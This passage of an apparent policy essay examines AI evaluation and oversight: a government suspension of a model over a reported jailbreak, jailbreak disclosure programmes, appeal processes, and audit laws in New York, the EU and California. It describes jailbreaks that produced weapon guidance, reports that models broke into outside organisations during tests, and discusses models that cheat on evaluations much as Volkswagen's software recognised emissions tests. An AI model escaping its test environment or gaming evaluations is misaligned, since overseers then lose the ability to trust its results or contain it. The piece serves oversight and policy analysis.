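On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which evaluators had taken part, whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis and had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat sending prompts to a model as exporting its technology.

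The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on the point. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

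By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published its own account. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the whole model had to be withdrawn.

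#### What was missing

| Element | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reasons | The letter cited foreign military intelligence and did not mention the reported jailbreak |
| Evidence | Officials described it verbally at first, and Anthropic had to work out which report they were relying on |
| A different reviewer | None; the Commerce Department imposed the controls and decided when to lift them |
| Deadline | 90 minutes for Anthropic, by its own account; none for the government |
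| Published outcome | Access returned, but the government published no finding on how severe the jailbreak was |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other departments formally reviewed the order and that Kessler said none had to. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

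Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish such letters and has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China. Those letters concern sales to particular buyers, whereas this one took a product away from hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the informal process was in some ways worse than a formal licensing system, which would at least have provided public reasons and a way to appeal. Cato and the Center for American Progress seldom agree about regulation, so their agreement here is some evidence that the complaint is not purely partisan.

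The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Fable 5 came back in less than 30 days, so the expiry date would have made no difference. The written finding would have helped more, because Anthropic could have answered it on the first weekend.

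Nobody ruled on the dispute. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and the government lifted the controls. This may be a good bargain for the public, but the next developer to receive such a letter cannot learn from it how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify one. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the June executive order also does not specify who decides when government testers and a developer disagree about severity.

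### Researchers with nowhere to report

Amazon could take its finding directly to the Treasury Secretary, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, described what happens to those people.

Many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for researchers to report security flaws, if they have such programmes. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so users should report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this. A thumbs-down button brought no acknowledgement, and a legal form carried a notice that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither had a place to explain how the jailbreak worked.

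In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers, one with clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Somebody may have read the report and fixed the problem, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer grades the finding against a rubric that the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

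Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense until the developer has fixed it, but permanent secrecy is harder to defend. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether these agreements allow a researcher to warn the other companies. A researcher who believes the developer graded a finding too low also cannot show it to anyone who might dispute the grade.

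Researchers who work outside these programmes can break a developer's terms of use by testing its model for harmful answers, so reporting what they found may mean admitting a violation. Developers may also prefer not to acknowledge a report, because the record could help victims prove negligence. These obstacles push some researchers to publish their jailbreaks, which attackers can then use.

#### Anthropic's cyber channel

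After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a much better channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay, and it does not cover other models or other dangers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons because the government pressured it over hacking. The timing supports them, but another possible reason is that security researchers have well-established practices for disclosing software flaws safely, while there is less agreement about how much anyone can safely publish on biological weapons. That might justify stricter rules about disclosing details, but hardly a ban on ever mentioning that a jailbreak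 existed.

### An independent appeal and a clearinghouse

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their severity rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. If a developer grades submissions itself, a researcher who disagrees with a grade should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert, who would assess the finding against the same rubric. The developer could still override the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the override in published statistics.

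Because the developer makes the final decision, the appeal works mainly through the threat of embarrassment. One override in 50 appeals would look like an honest disagreement, while 30 would suggest that the developer was ignoring its experts. If there were few appeals, the number of overrides would reveal little, so the developer should also publish a short reason for each one. As with any other evaluator, the expert would need to be someone the developer did not choose alone.

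The longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports about every developer's models. It would grade the reports against one rubric and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher who reported it could publish and receive credit and a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

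The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Its most useful feature for researchers is that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel, on behalf of 34 authors, proposed a similar centre for AI in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They also proposed standard report forms and a promise by developers not to sue researchers who follow the rules. The forms would include how often a flaw appears, which would help a reviewer tell a jailbreak that works reliably from one that worked by chance.

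In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released a first piece of this system, a free, open-source tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It gives researchers a way to report a flaw when the developer offers no channel. But the project is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to engage with it.

A clearinghouse would have its own risks. A collection of unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would be an attractive target for thieves. If developers funded the clearinghouse, they could threaten to withdraw their money. It would also deal only with flaws that somebody can demonstrate. A researcher who thinks a developer's biology test was too easy has no jailbreak to submit, and would need a way to challenge the test itself.

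### Correcting errors without a veto

Developers should be able to see a draft report and point out mistakes. An evaluator might have tested an old version of the model, misread a log or accidentally left a safeguard off. Publishing such an error would mislead the public and harm the developer.

To correct a report, the developer identifies a factual statement and supplies evidence against it, and the evaluator decides whether to change the text. A veto would let the developer remove any statement it dislikes. The developer can request a correction if, for example, the report says the evaluator tested version 5.2 when it tested 5.1. If the developer thinks it is unfair to call a failure serious, that is a disagreement about judgement and belongs in a response that the evaluator prints next to the report.

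Even honest corrections can bias a report. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, five that make the model look worse than it is and five that make it look better. If the developer points out only the first five, the final report has half as many errors, but they all make the model look better than it is. Evaluators can reduce this bias by asking the developer to confirm in writing that it has also reported any errors in its favour, and by giving the draft to a second reader with no connection to the developer. They can also publish a list of the changes the developer requested and which ones they accepted.

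Redactions need to be treated separately from corrections, because a developer may have good reason to remove a true statement. If the developer presents a redaction as a correction, readers will wrongly conclude that the evaluator made a mistake.

### Appeals that wear evaluators down

An appeal takes an evaluator's time even when it fails, because the evaluator has to check every objection in case a few are right. If a developer sends 40 objections to a draft and each takes two working days to check, the evaluator needs 80 working days, or four weeks for a team of four. A large company can write those objections in an afternoon, possibly with its own model's help.

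Who benefits from a delay depends on whether the model stays on sale during the dispute. If it does, the developer keeps earning money, but if it doesn't, the developer loses money every day and may accept poor terms to end the dispute. Anthropic was in that second position in June, and a government that wanted concessions would have had little reason to hurry.

A fixed timetable limits both kinds of pressure. For example, the developer might have ten working days to submit all its objections together, and an independent reviewer might have twenty more to decide on them. The evaluator would publish on the planned date, with any unresolved objections attached. A restriction on a model would stay in force during the appeal. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the restriction would lapse unless the government could show new evidence of danger.

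A developer could also pay a fee for each appeal and get it back if the appeal succeeds, with the money from failed appeals going towards the evaluator's costs. Independent researchers should be exempt, because a fee would stop them from appealing. Outsiders can abuse the process too, for instance if a competitor floods a developer with trivial complaints. Requiring complainants to disclose their commercial interests and grouping duplicate reports would deal with much of this abuse.

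### What certifiers already have to do

Firms that certify products have handled both appeals and complaints for years. Under the standard they follow, ISO/IEC 17065, a client can appeal by asking the certifier to reconsider a decision about the client's own product, such as the loss of a certificate. Anyone can file a complaint, including a customer who thinks a certified product is unsafe.

Under the standard's 2012 edition, a certifier must have a documented process for handling complaints and appeals. It must acknowledge each formal complaint or appeal, gather and check the necessary information, and record what it did. Someone who was not involved in the original certification must make or approve the decision. People who worked for the client or advised it in the previous two years cannot do so. The certifier must then formally notify an appellant of the outcome, and a complainant whenever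 possible.

Barton-Cooper's automated reply might have counted as an acknowledgement under these rules, but SpaceXAI would also have had to investigate and, if possible, report back. The Commerce Department would have needed someone other than the officials behind the Fable 5 order to review it. The two-year rule is stricter than AEF-1, which does not ask evaluators about recent jobs.

The certifiers' rules also have gaps. They set no fixed deadline for a decision, do not require the certifier to publish the outcome, and give a complainant no right to see the evidence. They work best when the certifier judged the product against clear written requirements, because a reviewer can then check whether the certifier applied them properly. Until developers agree on a common scale for jailbreak severity, a reviewer would have much less basis for checking a severity rating.

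A certifier that ignores complaints can lose its accreditation, and with it much of its business. Most AI evaluators and developers' reporting programmes have no accreditation body overseeing them, so a researcher whose complaint goes unanswered has nowhere else to take it.

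## What happened where testing became law?

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, and its experience is not encouraging, even though a law ought to make paper compliance harder than a voluntary standard does. Regulators can fine a company that breaks a law or take its product off the market, while a company that ignores a voluntary standard risks only embarrassment.

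### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

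The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may then be easier to sue under other laws.

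The bigger weakness is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls this "unfettered discretion" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

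For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may have used no such software or decided that theirs fell outside the rules. An outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

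Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. Suppose 30 of 100 tools have ratios below 0.8. If half the employers with good results publish them, but only one in thirty of those with bad results does, the public sees 35 good audits and one bad audit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

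Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. By January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper was using *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* to tell employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Better inspections should catch more employers who break the rules, but not those who avoid them lawfully. To fix that, the city could require every large employer to file a yearly statement listing the hiring software it uses and explaining why it thinks each tool is covered or exempt. Inspectors could then check the statement against the software the company had bought.

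### How Volkswagen passed

American law on car emissions had much of what New York's hiring law lacks. It limited nitrogen oxides from the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold to 0.07 grams per mile, and it banned software that switched off pollution controls outside the test. Carmakers also needed a certificate to sell a new model, and Volkswagen got its certificates despite these rules.

The emissions test was predictable. A driver followed a published schedule of speeds in a laboratory while the car's wheels turned on rollers. The steering wheel hardly moved, unlike on a real journey. Volkswagen's software used signs like this to recognise the test and turned the pollution controls up until it was over. Government laboratories rechecked some cars, but under the same conditions, so the software could recognise those tests too.

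Engineers at West Virginia University found the problem by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had hired them because it wanted evidence that diesel cars built for America's strict limits ran cleanly on the road, so that it could press for equally clean cars in Europe. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. They also took one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back.

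Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it in real traffic. The same two Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory, which made the road results hard to dismiss.

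For more than a year, Volkswagen offered technical explanations for its diesel cars' high emissions. In December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests only after regulators refused to certify the next year's diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and fix or buy back cars.

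In the earlier formula, the law was weak on *s* and strong on *a*. It set a measurable limit with a severe consequence for breaking it, but the official test had almost no chance of flagging a car built to recognise the test. The law banned this cheating but did not require the one kind of test that would have exposed it.

Europe also lacked the means to respond. By 2011, European Commission scientists had measured high emissions from diesel cars on the road. But national authorities approved the cars, and a manufacturer could choose which country's authority to use. The EU has since added a road test for new models, and since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

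AI regulators can copy the unannounced test in realistic conditions, but they will find the results harder to interpret. Everyone agreed on how to measure nitrogen oxides, so a reading 35 times over the limit was conclusive. There may be no comparable measurement for a model that behaves worse with real users than in the laboratory. The researchers could also borrow or rent a car without asking Volkswagen, but outsiders can't get access to a model that a developer uses only internally without asking the developer.

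### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so most providers rely on the Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

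The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute republishes, is stricter than the developers' own frameworks in several ways. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. Taken literally, "measurable" rules out thresholds like "meaningful uplift". The signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections and reassess, or restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

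The developer still sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether they are met. By the day of release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change its mind. It may redact only what national security laws require. But the report is not a request for permission to release. A developer acting in good faith can also send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

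#### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent external evaluators before release, with two exceptions.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, know of no change that would materially raise the risk, and show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't matter for the risk. This sensibly spares small updates from outside testing, and a developer could hardly use it for a model that advances the frontier. But the developer runs the comparison itself, on what the Code calls "light-weight benchmarks". If the developer elicits the new model's abilities badly, the low score can exempt the model from the outside test that might have revealed the mistake.

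The other exception applies if the developer searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so an honest search could fail. A search could also fail because the developer offered terms that no reputable evaluator would accept, and the Code does not say whether such a search counts. A developer that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office. If it found no evaluator, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

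The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify how much income from one client amounts to dependence. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer is probably independent and one that earns 60% probably isn't, but many will fall in between. The definition also leaves out stakes held by the developer's competitors. Nobody accredits the evaluators, so the developer judges whether they are qualified and explains its choice to the AI Office.

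The Code's provision on access is also open to argument. Charnock and colleagues complain that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. For example, it lists activations and model versions with fewer safeguards, but only "as appropriate".

#### Testing after release

Once a model is on the market, the Code imposes a separate duty, its nearest equivalent to the portable equipment in the Volkswagens. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, to its reasoning traces, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against evaluators for their testing or findings if they follow basic rules, such as not endangering the public, and it may not train on their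 tests without permission. It can delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger.

These terms are better than most that developers have offered voluntarily. They would be even more valuable if evaluators could start work before release, when a bad result could prevent harm.

### Four months of enforcement

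The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

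Since then, the Commission has asked many questions:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases |
| October | The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations during tests |
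| November | News reports described requests for more detail, including on whether new models are becoming harder to monitor |
| Early December | The Commission was assessing the two companies' replies |

The August date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the spokesman, who insisted that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". By 6 December, though, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might do so that month or in January.

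The lack of a fine so far is weak evidence that the law will fail, because four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company. The Commission's questions may also have some effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and security after the incidents. A company that expects such questions has a reason to make changes it can point to.

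#### Does the Act cover the incidents?

The Commission's first big case may depend on the AI Act's scope, as so much did in New York. The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

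The Code's signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. That supports the Commission's argument, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the exemption covers these tests, a developer could keep its most dangerous experiments outside the Act by never selling the model, an option Volkswagen didn't have because its software had to be in cars for sale.

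The incidents also tested the reporting rules. Signatories must file an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That was in July, when the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for failing to report.

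#### Who checks the reports?

The AI Office has few people to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. In November, campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on providers' self-declarations, and asked them to build the capacity to verify these.

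The Code helps the AI Office check developers' evaluations by requiring each report to include at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to catch problems reliably. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a case (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 would have a 99.5% chance. The AI Office can demand more samples, and a small team could easily read 50 transcripts. It would be safer for the AI Office to pick the samples itself than to rely on the developer to choose them at random.

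The AI Office can get help from outsiders. It has opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and it can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these for internal models, because nobody outside the company can test those models.

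### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can lawfully report that none were. A developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

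A developer that breaks its promises may now be violating the law, which also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law mostly addresses gaps between a developer's policy and its practice, because the developer still chooses its own thresholds and tests.

The version of New York State's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

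| Law | Must an outsider test or audit? | Who decides what is unacceptable? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Yes, every year, if the employer decides that the law applies | Nobody; there is no pass mark | $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer, though the AI Office can intervene | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
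| SB 53 | No | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A single safety framework can meet much of what both the EU's Code and SB 53 require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both. This weakens companies' common objection that they can't follow a different set of rules in every jurisdiction. The objection is stronger for audits, where two jurisdictions could make a developer pay twice for much the same work.

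### California turns to the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws regulating the people who check AI systems. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not registered from carrying out a "covered AI audit" after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

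De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* points out that neither law yet requires an audit of any model. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Newsom's office has since gone further, announcing ["next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight"] in November.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces the state's plan for mandatory standards, but the plan does not oblige developers to do anything until it becomes law.

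Setting up the auditors first makes some sense. If California had required audits immediately, developers would have hired whoever was available, and the state would have had no way to exclude bad auditors. With a registry, auditors also risk being struck off, which raises *P*, the loss from being exposed, in the earlier formula for when softening a report is worthwhile. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

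The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The argument has some merit, because auditors can't apply standards that don't exist, and a state that writes them too early may lock in poor ones. But waiting also has a drawback, since the registry will not be complete until 2029 and several generations of models will come out before then.

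A more serious problem is that both laws define a covered audit, the kind registered auditors will perform, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This resembles ISO/IEC 42001 certification more than a test of a model. Requiring these audits would make the paperwork more reliable, but it would reduce risk only where developers had been breaking their own rules.

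#### Who audits the auditors?

Registering auditors is also easier than checking their work. New York City's rules bar an auditor who helped build or sell the hiring tool, or who has a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But the city does not accredit auditors, and the employer chooses and pays them, as the factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. So two honest auditors could examine the same tool in quite different ways.

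American financial auditing offers a stronger model. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Its funding comes mainly from compulsory fees on listed companies, so an auditor's client can't cut the board's budget after an awkward finding.

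The Board's staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in their 2023 inspections. That figure overstates the problem in ordinary audits because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones, and a deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. It still shows that licensed professionals with a century of shared standards often fall short when someone rechecks their work. AI auditors have newer standards and much less practice, so California should expect to find at least as many problems if it gives its registry the power and staff to inspect their audits.
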